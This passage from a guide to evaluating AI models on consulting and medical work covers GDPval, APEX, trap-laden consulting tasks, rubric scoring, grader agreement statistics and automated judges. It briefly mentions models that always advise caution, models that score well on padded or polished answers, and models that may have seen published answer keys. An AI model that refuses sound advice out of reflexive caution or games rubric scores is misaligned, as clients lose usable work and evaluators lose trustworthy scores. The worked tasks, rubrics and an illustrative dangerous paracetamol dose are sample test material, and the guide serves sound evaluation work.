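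A loss can also mean different things. The researchers gave other experts a set of GPT-5's losing deliverables and asked how bad each one was. The most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ones, roughly 3% of all ratings, were for harmful or dangerously wrong work, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

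If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons and 3% of those losses involved severe errors, then just under 2% of everything it produced did. That may be an underestimate, because nobody rated the severity of errors in the deliverables that won, and a grader who liked a polished report may have missed a dangerous mistake in it. Nobody rated the severity of the professionals' errors either, so we can't tell from the 2% whether GPT-5 made severe errors more often than they did.

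Another experiment tested how much the models depended on detailed instructions. The researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the short prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the task set, so its scores can't be compared with the main results. The finding still matters for consulting, because clients rarely explain which spreadsheet cell to use.

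GDPval also covers only a small part of each job. The US Department of Labor's occupational database lists 1,470 tasks for these occupations, and the published set involves 208 of them, or 14%. GDPval excludes work that depends on talking to people, on proprietary software or on extensive tacit knowledge. With only five published tasks per occupation, one task that happens to suit a model can change its score for that occupation a lot.

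### Rubrics and simulated projects

*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes APEX-v1-extended, a rubric-based test of AI models from Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. The test has 100 unpublished cases for each of four jobs: management consultant, investment banking associate, corporate lawyer and primary care physician. A case would take a professional 2.7 hours on average. A consulting case has about three source documents and 15 criteria. An automated judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the average share met over eight attempts.

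The criteria are specific enough that a non-specialist could check many of them. In a published banking case, for example, one criterion requires an annual return of 29.79% and accepts 29.49% to 30.09%. Anyone can check whether the answer gives a return in that range, though it takes a banker to calculate it.

In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tried to make the work more like a real project. They tested agents, which are models that can use software over many steps without supervision. Teams of professionals first spent five to ten days acting out a project, with one person as the client and others as partners or analysts. In one project, consultants advised a wellness company on which foreign markets to enter. The teams sent emails, did research and built spreadsheets, leaving an average of 166 files per project. They then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete from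 those files, 160 each in consulting, banking and law.

A consulting task in APEX-Agents has about five criteria, and the agent has to meet all of them to pass. This is much stricter than averaging its scores on the criteria. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 66% of tasks with four criteria but only 21% of tasks with fifteen. Pass rates are therefore hard to compare between tests whose tasks have different numbers of criteria.

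Experts who had not worked on the tasks did 96 of them from scratch, which exposed a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or other task details in 10%. The tasks had already been through several rounds of review, so doing a task can reveal problems that careful reading misses. The paper doesn't report how many of the experts' own attempts met every criterion, so the models' scores have no human baseline.

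In January 2026, the best agent completed 24.0% of tasks, and the best consulting score was 22.7%. Agents were also inconsistent. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no agent passed more than 13.4% on all eight. The 13.4% figure matters more to a client who gets only one report.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Mercor (2026) released a revised version on 8 September that no longer rewards noncommittal answers, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on it, at 68.6%. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* page later listed the same score for Fable 5.1 but put Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, at 82.4%. Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 80.0% of the consulting tasks. Progress on APEX-v1-extended looks slower, but the latest consulting scores, in Mercor's *Best AI models for consulting associates (June 2026)*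 (2026), predate these models.

| Test | What the score measures | Best consulting score at publication | Later consulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-v1-extended | Average share of criteria met | 64.0% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) | 66.9% (GPT-5.2 Codex, June 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Share of tasks with every criterion met | 22.7% (GPT-5.2, January 2026) | 80.0% (Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026) |

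Better models probably explain much of the rise from 22.7% to 80.0%, but not necessarily all of it. Mercor also changed the task instructions, tools and simulated environments. Newer models may also have seen the answers, because Vidgen and colleagues published all 480 tasks with their rubrics and correct outputs in January. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* now says that only a subset of the tasks is public, but any tasks kept from the January version have already been published. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon is better evidence of recent progress, because both scores appear to come from the revised version.

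Mercor has a commercial interest in these results. The same page advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks from the network of experts who built the test, and the consulting page promotes Mercor's consultants as the people who can make a model's analysis fit for a client. Low scores help Mercor sell experts and training data, and rising scores help show that the data works. Sacra, which researches companies for investors, reports that a model trained on nearly 2,000 of Mercor's cases took first place on Mercor's own corporate law test, with 26.6%. The model may have become better at legal work, or it may have learned what Mercor's experts tend to put in a rubric. A test from a company with no connection to the training data would help show which.

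The consulting tasks also cover less than the word "consulting" suggests. The largest groups are scenario analysis, with 35 tasks, and the analysis of surveys and interviews, with 31. Only five tasks are strategy recommendations. Only 11 require a file such as a report or spreadsheet, and the rest need just a written message. An 80% score is good evidence that a model can find and analyse information in a messy project folder, but weak evidence that it can advise a board.

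### Planting mistakes in the client's files

Real clients send files that contradict each other. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) describes a test of 70 consulting tasks, built for Deccan AI, that reproduces this problem. Each task has two to four files with deliberate traps, such as a footnote that contradicts the main text or two tables in different units.

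In one trap, a call centre wants to know how far it is behind its best competitors. Its average call takes 6.8 minutes, and a presentation gives the competitors' average as 5.5. According to a policy footnote, the 5.5 leaves out training and complex calls, and the true figure is 6.2. An agent that misses the footnote reports a gap of 1.3 minutes instead of 0.6.

The test combined about 15 yes-or-no checks per task with marks from 0 to 3 for reasoning, relevance, execution, format and data accuracy. An answer was acceptable if it passed at least 80% of the checks, averaged at least 2.5 marks and had no zeros. OpenAI's o3-deep-research produced acceptable answers to 11 of the 70 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to nine each. On 45 tasks, all three failed. The results were too close to show which model was best at producing acceptable work.

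Former consultants graded the answers, with one grader for each. A second consultant reviewed the grades, but only to decide whether they were defensible, so the review can't show how often two consultants would agree if they graded separately. Asthana and colleagues plan to have two people grade some answers independently in the next version. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. For example, Gemini's acceptance rate is 12.9% in the main results but 21.4% in an appendix.

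A trap also has to lead to an answer that careful consultants would accept, and one of the published examples shows how hard this is. A clothing company has to ship 4,500 containers from Shenzhen to Rotterdam. A fixed contract costs $2,200 per container, or $9.9 million. On the open market the company would pay $1,100 per container plus the price of 8,100 tons of fuel. The client's policy file lists an outdated fuel price of $400 a ton, which makes the open market look much cheaper, at $8.19 million. The agent is supposed to look up the current price, which is $620 a ton. That raises the open-market cost to $9.97 million, so the fixed contract is the recommendation in the answer key.

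The two options cost the same when fuel is at $611 a ton:

($9,900,000 − $4,950,000) ÷ 8,100 = $611

The paper's expected price is between about $600 and $650. If an agent looked up the price on a day when it was $605, the open market would be cheaper by about $50,000, and the agent's correct answer would not match the key. Even at $620, the difference is only 0.7% of the cost. A sensible consultant might tell the client that the prices are practically equal, and that the choice depends on how much the client would pay to avoid the risk of rising fuel prices.

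Another task depends on a judgment that no calculation can settle. An Indian maker of car parts wants to win 10% of the European market within five years through exports alone, which would require sales of 43.5 billion rupees. According to the answer key, the company should not enter the market, because sales would reach only 30.5 billion even on an optimistic estimate. That estimate assumes the company could win 5% of sales to carmakers, who are hard to win because they are locked into long-term supply relationships. At 8.7%, it would reach the target. The key may well be right, but a second consultant should make her own estimate before a non-specialist relies on the key.

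### A worked task about closing a warehouse

The following task is invented, but a consultant could write one like it from a past project by changing the names and figures. The finance director of a furniture retailer sends this request:

"We are thinking of closing our Southfield warehouse on 1 January 2027 and supplying its customers from Northgate. By my figures this would save about £0.9 million a year. Should we go ahead? Please send a two-page memo for the board, and the spreadsheet behind it."

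The model also gets four files.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Summary sheet | Southfield's annual costs: £1.0 million for staff, £0.6 million for rent and £0.3 million for other running costs. Orders in 2025: 90,000 |
| Order log | Southfield's orders for each month of 2025, adding up to 210,000 |
| Courier's quote | An extra £11 for every order sent from Northgate instead of Southfield |
| Lease | Rent due until 31 December 2028, with no early exit and no subletting |

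The deliberate inconsistency is in the number of orders. In the log, the orders from January to June add up to 90,000, so someone has copied a half-year total into the summary. Doubling it would also give the wrong answer, because the second half of the year is busier.

The finance director subtracted the extra delivery cost of 90,000 orders (£0.99 million) from Southfield's annual costs of £1.9 million, and got a saving of £0.91 million. With 210,000 orders, the extra delivery cost is £2.31 million, and closing the warehouse would lose the company £0.41 million a year. Until the lease ends, the company would still be paying the rent, so it would save only £1.3 million of the £1.9 million and lose £1.01 million a year.

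A good memo would advise the board to keep the warehouse open for now, explain the mistake in the summary and suggest another way to cut costs. Before any model attempts the task, a second consultant should do it without being told about the trap. If she misses the inconsistency, it may be too well hidden to be fair.

The author must also make sure that the answer doesn't depend on a small detail, as it did with the price of fuel. Even after the lease ends, closing Southfield would break even only if its orders fell by 18%, to about 173,000, which leaves a reasonable margin.

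The rubric has eight criteria worth 20 points.

| Criterion | Points | Can a non-consultant check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uses 210,000 orders and tells the client that the summary covers only half the year | 3 | Yes, by looking for the number and the explanation |
| 2. Puts the extra delivery cost at £2.31 million a year (£2.30–2.32 million accepted) | 1 | Yes, with a calculator |
| 3. Does not count the rent as a saving before 2029 | 2 | Yes, by comparing the spreadsheet with the lease |
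| 4. Gives the annual loss as £1.01 million until the end of 2028 and £0.41 million afterwards | 2 | Yes, with a calculator |
| 5. Recommends on the first page that the warehouse stay open for now | 2 | Yes |
| 6. Provides a spreadsheet that recalculates when the inputs change | 1 | Yes. With 150,000 orders, the extra delivery cost should change to £1.65 million |
| 7. Identifies the assumptions that matter most and shows how far each would have to move to change the advice | 4 | Partly. She can check the arithmetic, but not whether these are the right assumptions |
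| 8. Suggests a practical alternative that would reduce the client's costs | 5 | No. A consultant has to judge whether it would work for this client |

A non-consultant can score the first six criteria, worth 11 points, but only because a consultant has already worked out the answers. The other nine points are for judgment, and a consultant should award them. A rubric with only the first six criteria would cost less to grade but would mostly test careful reading and arithmetic.

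The total score can hide a severe error. Suppose a model misses the trap and uses 90,000 orders. It loses the points for criteria 1, 2, 4 and 5, but could still get the other 12 points, or 60%, which is only slightly below the leading consulting score on APEX-v1-extended. A client who followed its advice would close a warehouse and lose £1 million a year. The evaluator should therefore record separately whether the model recommended closing. Requiring a model to meet every criterion, as APEX-Agents does, would catch this mistake, but would also fail an excellent memo whose spreadsheet doesn't recalculate.

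She should also run a second version in which the order log adds up to 90,000 for the whole year. The summary is then correct, and the memo should recommend closing, which saves £0.31 million a year until the lease ends and £0.91 million a year afterwards. Like the safe renewals in the physician's test plan, this version exposes a model that always advises caution or reports a mistake in every set of files.

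### What the warehouse task leaves out

In practice, a consultant would probably first ask why the finance director wants to close the warehouse. The real problem may be that the company delivers cheap items for free, which moving the stock would not solve. The task can't test whether a model would discover this, because its author has already chosen the question. Published tests have the same limitation. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified, and the instructions for APEX-Agents state that the agent cannot ask for clarification. GDPval's shortened prompts required GPT-5 to work out how to do a job, but not whether the client had asked for the right one.

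A written task also leaves out most of the consultant's contact with people. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 77 consultants, who said they spent 19% of their time in meetings and another 15% on communications. Within their core work, 10% of the time went on contact with customers. A finance director who has promised the board a saving may not want to hear that his figures cover only half a year, and a correct memo is of little use if he refuses to pass it on.

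An evaluator can test some of this with a simulated conversation like the ones in medical exams. An actor plays the finance director and reveals the free deliveries only if the model asks what has pushed costs up. When the model reports the mistake, the actor objects that the board has already seen the figures. A consultant then grades the transcript on whether the model found the underlying problem and stuck to its conclusion without insulting the client.

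Finding out whether the advice worked is harder. If the company keeps the warehouse, nobody will learn exactly what closing it would have cost, and a consultant who grades the memo is only predicting that the advice is good.

Old projects can partly solve the problem. Suppose a consulting firm has records of 20 warehouse closures, with the client's files from before each decision and the delivery costs a year later. The evaluator could give a model the files, ask it to predict those costs, and compare its errors with those in the firm's original forecasts. The closures must not have been in the news, or the model may already know how they turned out. The comparison would show whether the model forecasts delivery costs better than the firm did, and a non-consultant could do the scoring. But it would not show whether closing the warehouses was a good idea, because the firm doesn't know what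 would have happened if they had stayed open.

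## Grading open-ended specialist work

Paying experts to grade every letter, memo or report a model writes is expensive, so many large tests use automated judges, which are language models that do the grading instead. Whether the graders are people or models, a non-specialist can measure how often they agree and find the criteria they disagree about.

### Pairwise comparison and rubrics

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two unlabelled pieces of work and picks the better one. She can consider anything she notices, including faults that nobody anticipated. But the result is only relative, so if a model's reports beat a professional's 60% of the time, the client still doesn't know whether the model's are good enough to use, and both reports in a pair may contain the same dangerous mistake.

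A rubric gives each answer its own score and shows where the answer lost points. Other graders can apply the same rubric to next year's model. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of.

In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods to test software from Canvas Medical that turns recordings of appointments into medical notes. For each case, a clinician compared three to five notes from different versions of the software, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. An automated judge then scored each of those two notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

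A non-specialist can run this check without understanding the notes. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics the project produced passed. Some of the others may have been early drafts, but the low pass rate suggests that experts often find it hard to put their preferences into criteria.

The best and worst notes are also the easiest to tell apart. When two clinicians' rubrics each ranked ten notes from the later versions of the software, their rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.38 to 0.43. Tau runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.4 means the two rankings agree on the order of 70% of the pairs of notes.

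With earlier versions of the software, the clinicians' rubrics agreed better with each other than with rubrics written by a language model. With later versions, the model's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' about as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other, at roughly a thousandth of the cost. But by then most notes scored so highly that they were hard to rank.

### Calculating a rubric score

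Let *w* be the points for a criterion, and let *s* be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Then

score = sum of (*w* × *s*) over all criteria ÷ sum of the positive points

Canvas Medical's rubrics have only positive points, while other rubrics also subtract points for harmful content. HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded by rubric, uses weights from −10 to +10 (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*).

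In the invented example below, a patient who takes the blood thinner apixaban asks what to take for a sore knee.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen and explains the risk of bleeding | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 5 | No | Yes |
| Asks about liver disease and other medicines | 5 | No | Yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 3 | Yes | Yes |
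| Recommends more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day | −10 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **10 ÷ 20 = 50%** | **(20 − 10) ÷ 20 = 50%** |

Answer A is safe but leaves the patient without a painkiller. The dose in answer B, 8 grams of paracetamol a day, could destroy his liver. Both answers get the same score, so even a rubric with negative points needs a separate count of severe errors. Without the last criterion, answer B would have scored 100%.

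*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from Alibaba with 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Each case has 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, with no penalties. The researchers acknowledge that equal weighting doesn't account for how serious different errors are.

Zheng and colleagues also worried that a model could collect scattered points without covering the essentials, so they added a second score. An answer earns nothing for the first nine criteria it meets and 1/21 of the full mark for each one after that. The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of the criteria but got only 32.9% on the second score. The formula produces nearly all of this gap, which the researchers treat as their central finding. An answer that met 52.1% of the criteria, or 15.63 out of 30, would get (15.63 − 9) ÷ 21 ≈ 32%, whichever criteria they were.

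In the same study, the 11 models met an average of 60.2% of the general criteria, such as communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the clinical content of the case. An evaluator should report the two scores separately, because polite, well-organised answers can raise the total a good deal.

### Measuring agreement between graders

Raw agreement, the share of grades on which two graders agree, can be misleading when one grade is much more common than the other. If two physicians each mark the same 100 answers as safe or dangerous, and both mark almost all of them safe, their raw agreement will be high even if they never agree on which answers are dangerous.

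| | Dr Shaw: safe | Dr Shaw: dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dr Amin: safe** | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| **Dr Amin: dangerous** | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The graders agree on 90 of the 100 answers, so raw agreement is 90%. But of the 11 answers that at least one grader considers dangerous, they agree on only one.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. If both physicians marked 94% of answers as safe at random, they would agree 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 88.72% of the time. Then

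kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the physicians had each called half the answers dangerous and agreed on 90% of all the answers, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

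alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ chance disagreement

The physicians gave 200 grades in total, 12 of which were "dangerous". Two grades picked at random from the 200 would differ 11.3% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.113 = 0.12, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it can handle any number of graders, answers that only some of them graded, and scales on which a difference of one point matters less than a difference of five.

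Forum AI wants an alpha of at least 0.67 before it builds an automated judge. Goldfarb and colleagues report that two experts reached 0.69 when they marked whether about 150 news sources were state-controlled. Few of the sources were state-controlled, so the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.83). An evaluator who wants a more precise estimate for a rare error has to add examples of it. But this also changes the level of chance agreement, so kappas from tests with different mixes of answers are hard to compare.

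Raw agreement and kappa can rank two sets of grades in opposite orders. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues at Harvard, 2026) collects physicians' scores from several earlier projects. The physicians had 92% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.68 on one set of difficult diagnoses, but 67% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.92 on another.

The figures differ partly because the researchers defined agreement differently for each set. In the first set, two scores on a scale from 0 to 5 agreed if they were within one point, and most answers scored highly. In the second set, which used a 19-point rubric, two scores agreed if they differed by no more than 10% of the maximum. The researchers also weighted kappa so that small differences between scores counted less than large ones. A reader who sees only one of these figures needs to know how the researchers defined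 agreement.

### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians had made for HealthBench. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation, a model's reply and one criterion, and marked whether the reply met the criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion.

The physicians were unanimous on 77.5% of the criteria. But they marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two physicians who passed that share at random would disagree only 35% of the time. Their alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only about 0.36.

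Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that differences between physicians, such as how strict they were, accounted for 2.4% of the variance in grades. Differences between criteria, such as how vague they were, accounted for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% to the individual case. Discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing strict graders would have made very little difference.

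Besides disagreement between physicians, the 81.8% includes real differences between replies, since some plainly met a criterion that others plainly failed. The 22.5% split rate implies that these differences make up roughly a quarter of it. The rest mixes physicians' different readings of a case with each physician's own inconsistency, and the two can't be separated because no physician graded the same case twice. Also, 94.1% of cases had only two graders, so a split usually doesn't show which view most physicians would take.

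Missing information was one of the few things that predicted disagreement. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, so Borgohain and Mariathas could compare 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split | Odds of a split compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
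| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians disagreed no more often when the medicine was uncertain, perhaps because they could agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. When the patient had left out something important, one physician might accept a reasonable assumption while another might expect the model to ask about it.

A test can still include cases with missing information, since patients do leave things out, but the rubric should then specify what the model ought to do about the gap, such as "Asks for the latest kidney result before suggesting a dose." A criterion like "Handles the missing kidney result appropriately" leaves each physician to decide what is appropriate.

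Better cases will not remove most of the disagreement, because these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Disagreement is also hard to predict. Given one case that physicians disagreed on and one that they didn't, a statistical model using features such as length and wording identified the disputed case only 58% of the time. Evaluators therefore need second graders on a random sample of cases, not just on those that look difficult.

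Agreement also depends on which model's answers the physicians are grading. Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about 11 models. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to agreement on met and unmet criteria. Scores ranged from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's. The answers that caused the most disagreement were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when the patient should go to hospital.

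### How well automated judges match experts

Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader for the work-sample tasks in GDPval. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Although these rates are close, the grader and the experts may make different kinds of mistakes. Some human errors cancel out when several people grade the same report. An automated grader that overrates long reports will probably do so every time, so running it again won't correct the error.

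Buckley and colleagues give a more detailed comparison. They collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Three leading models from early 2026 or before then scored the same answers with the same rubrics. The researchers also trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, to match the physicians' scores, and named the resulting judge PrecepTron. The table shows raw agreement with physicians.

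| Task | Physicians with each other | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult published diagnoses | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% |
| Decisions about treatment and tests | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% |
| Emergency department diagnoses | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% |

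None of the three leading models matched the physicians' grading on all five tasks, and a fixed adjustment could not correct the differences. Claude gave the published diagnoses an average score of 71%, compared with the physicians' 88%, but it graded the emergency cases more generously than the physicians did. A model that grades one medical task well therefore needs a new check before anyone uses it to grade another.

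PrecepTron learned from only 2 to 46 cases per task. For diagnostic reasoning, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. Putting five scored examples in the original model's prompt was much less reliable, and on consultation notes it reduced agreement from 76% to 67%. On the emergency cases, training raised raw agreement from 87% to 91% but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60.

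A judge trained in this way can also learn the physicians' leniency. In an experiment with shortened case descriptions, PrecepTron gave full marks to a list of three heart and thyroid conditions, although the patient had an abnormal passage between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment and suggest that the physicians' generous grading may explain it. But full marks required the correct diagnosis to be on the list, and it wasn't. A non-specialist could have noticed this by comparing the list with the recorded diagnosis.

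The group found no sign that the three leading models systematically favoured their own answers on the four tasks where it checked. This somewhat weakens the suspicion about OpenAI's judge in Medmarks but does not remove it, because the judge and the tasks were different.

A judge model's strictness can matter as much as its favouritism. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A smaller judge trained on physicians' decisions came closer to both groups. Switching judges changed absolute scores more than rankings, and four of the top five models stayed in the top five. As with wrong answer keys, excess strictness may not matter to someone choosing a model, but it makes every model look further from a physician's standard than it is.

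Forum AI first has experts apply a grading standard, and rewrites the standard if they disagree about it. It builds an automated judge only once the experts can apply the standard consistently, then compares the judge's grades with expert grades that were not used to build it. On whether an answer about the news was neutral, the experts agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.72, and the judge had an F1 of 0.86 against their agreed verdicts.

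Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to each design a judge of news sources without expert guidance. When spotting bad sources, these judges agreed with the experts at kappas of 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for Forum AI's judge. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody had told the agents what the experts meant by a bad source. But the result shows that a capable model won't work out a profession's standards from a short description of the task. Forum AI was also testing its own product, and only two experts graded each set.

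### Judges miss omissions, and rubrics miss invented facts

High overall agreement can hide a type of error that a judge almost never catches. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI scribes, which write medical notes from recorded consultations. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one known error. In 293 pairs, one note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 pairs, one note contained an added or altered fact. Eight versions of an automated judge read each note alongside the transcript.

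The researchers counted how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 50%. The eight versions got 79% to 94% when facts had been added or altered, but 50% to 63% when facts were missing. In practice, a judge sees only one note. When tested that way, the best of the scoring versions flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

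Omissions are harder for a judge to catch than inventions, because an invented allergy appears in the note and can be checked against the transcript, while a missing one does not appear at all. Asking the judge to check for completeness, or having it vote eight times, hardly helped. It did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A single prompt that followed this procedure caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. The same prompt had done little better than chance when the model could not reason at length, so the list alone was not enough.

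Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. The lead author works for Composo, which runs judges of this kind, so the poor results for its own judge are more credible. Fox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages, whether something was missing or wrong, so human grades are also an imperfect standard for testing judges.

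A rubric can help a grader notice omissions. For example, the item "Records the penicillin allergy" gives the grader a specific fact to check for. But the rubric won't cover facts its author didn't anticipate.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail*, using questions from HealthBench and two similar sets. They had OpenAI's o3 answer the questions, then used another model to insert one medical error into each answer. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and missed contraindications. An automated judge scored both versions of each answer with the original rubric.

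Damaging an answer most often left its score unchanged. On HealthBench, counting ties as half a win, the original answer beat the damaged one 59.9% of the time. The original won most pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics missed most often, although clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that these could change a patient's care.

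Some of the inserted errors were less serious. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, read 117 of the pairs and thought the error could change the diagnosis or treatment in about 80% of their reviews. The errors were also artificial, so the results don't show how often models make such mistakes on their own.

Criteria that name a specific fact catch more errors. In another experiment, when Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from a set of detailed rubrics, the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. A rubric for the patient with the sore knee should therefore include the maximum dose of paracetamol. If the criterion is only that the answer be "medically accurate", the judge has to rely on its own knowledge.

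A rubric can't list every possible false statement, so Farrow and colleagues also tried splitting answers into claims and searching the web for evidence. In 380 pairs where the rubric had given the same score to an original answer and a version with an inserted error, this method flagged the error about 78% of the time. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had checked the originals. The method is useful for choosing which claims a physician should check, but too unreliable for deducting points automatically.

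When the answer is supposed to come from particular documents, such as a patient's file or a client's spreadsheets, it is better to give the judge those documents and ask it to find a source for every number. The judges that spotted added facts so well in the scribe experiment had the transcript to check them against.

### Setting up the grading

The following procedure is for a test of letters to patients, but it would work for a consultant's memos too. The non-specialist runs it with the help of at least two physicians.

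1. Run a pilot. Buckley and colleagues recommend starting with 50 to 100 answers to a handful of cases. These should include poor, average and good answers, some of them by people, and some from the model that the test is for. A physician should also plant a few severe errors, because the evaluator can't find out whether graders catch dangerous advice if the pilot contains none.

2. Measure agreement. Two physicians grade every answer without seeing each other's marks. The evaluator calculates raw agreement and alpha for each criterion, and looks at the actual counts when a grade is rare. A low alpha on a criterion that nearly every answer meets may come from only two or three disputed answers.

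3. Repair the ambiguous criteria. The physicians explain each split, and the evaluator asks whether the case lacked information or the criterion had two meanings. "Gives good safety advice" might become "Tells the patient to seek urgent care for black stools". A clear definition can make a large difference. When Fox and colleagues had pairs of models grade how serious omissions were, kappa was 0.18 without a written scale and 0.66 with one, although the second test also used different models and a larger set of facts. The physicians then grade new answers with the revised rubric, because they will remember the old ones. If they still disagree for good medical reasons, the rubric should accept both views or leave the criterion out. Forum AI settles such disputes by majority vote, which produces a grade but hides the fact that experts were divided.

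4. Validate the judge on each criterion, using cases that played no part in writing its prompt or training it. An overall figure is not enough. If a rubric has ten criteria and the judge agrees with physicians 95% of the time on nine of them but only 50% on the one about dangerous doses, its overall agreement is still 90.5%. The evaluator should count separately how often the judge passes bad work and how often it fails good work. She can also add harmless padding to some answers to see whether their scores rise. Physicians should keep grading any criterion on which the judge does clearly worse than they do. The evaluator has to repeat the validation if the judge's model or prompt changes.

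5. Keep a human sample. Physicians grade a random selection of answers throughout the test, before they see the judge's marks. They should also read every answer that the judge flags as dangerous and some of those with the highest scores, where an invented fact may have gone unnoticed.

The evaluator can also use the random sample to correct for a judge that is too strict or too lenient. Suppose the judge marks 37% of 10,000 criteria as met. Physicians regrade a random 400 of them and mark 52% as met, while the judge had marked 38% of the same 400 as met. The judge is 14 points too strict on the sample, so the best estimate for the whole test is 37% + 14 points = 51%. The evaluator should make this correction separately for each model, because a judge may be stricter with one model's style than with another's.

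## Comparing a model with practising physicians

A non-specialist can't tell from a rubric score of 60% whether a model is good enough to use. To interpret such scores, researchers often compare them with a human baseline, which is how professionals scored on the same test. Microsoft, a group of hospital researchers and OpenAI have all published comparisons in which AI outscored physicians. The size of the AI's lead depended partly on who the physicians were and how they had to work.

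### Choosing the physicians and their working conditions

Buckley and colleagues ask whether a baseline should consist of average or expert physicians, and of generalists or subspecialists. The evaluator can decide by asking who would do the work if the model didn't. For a model that drafts replies in a family practice, family doctors are the right comparison. A patient with a rare cancer would otherwise see an oncologist, so a model that beats family doctors on rare cancers may still do worse than the oncologist.

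How much time physicians should get per case depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Giving them ten minutes and their usual reference sources shows how good current care is and whether a model might improve on it. Giving them unlimited time shows how close the model is to the best that people can do. Testing physicians without reference sources mostly measures memory, where a model has an obvious advantage.

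Pay also affects how hard physicians try, since no patient suffers if they get a test case wrong. As with graders, hourly pay is safer than a fee per case, and a bonus for accuracy helps. The physicians also need the same files and instructions as the model. If only the model is asked for a list of warning signs, the physicians will lose points for leaving it out.

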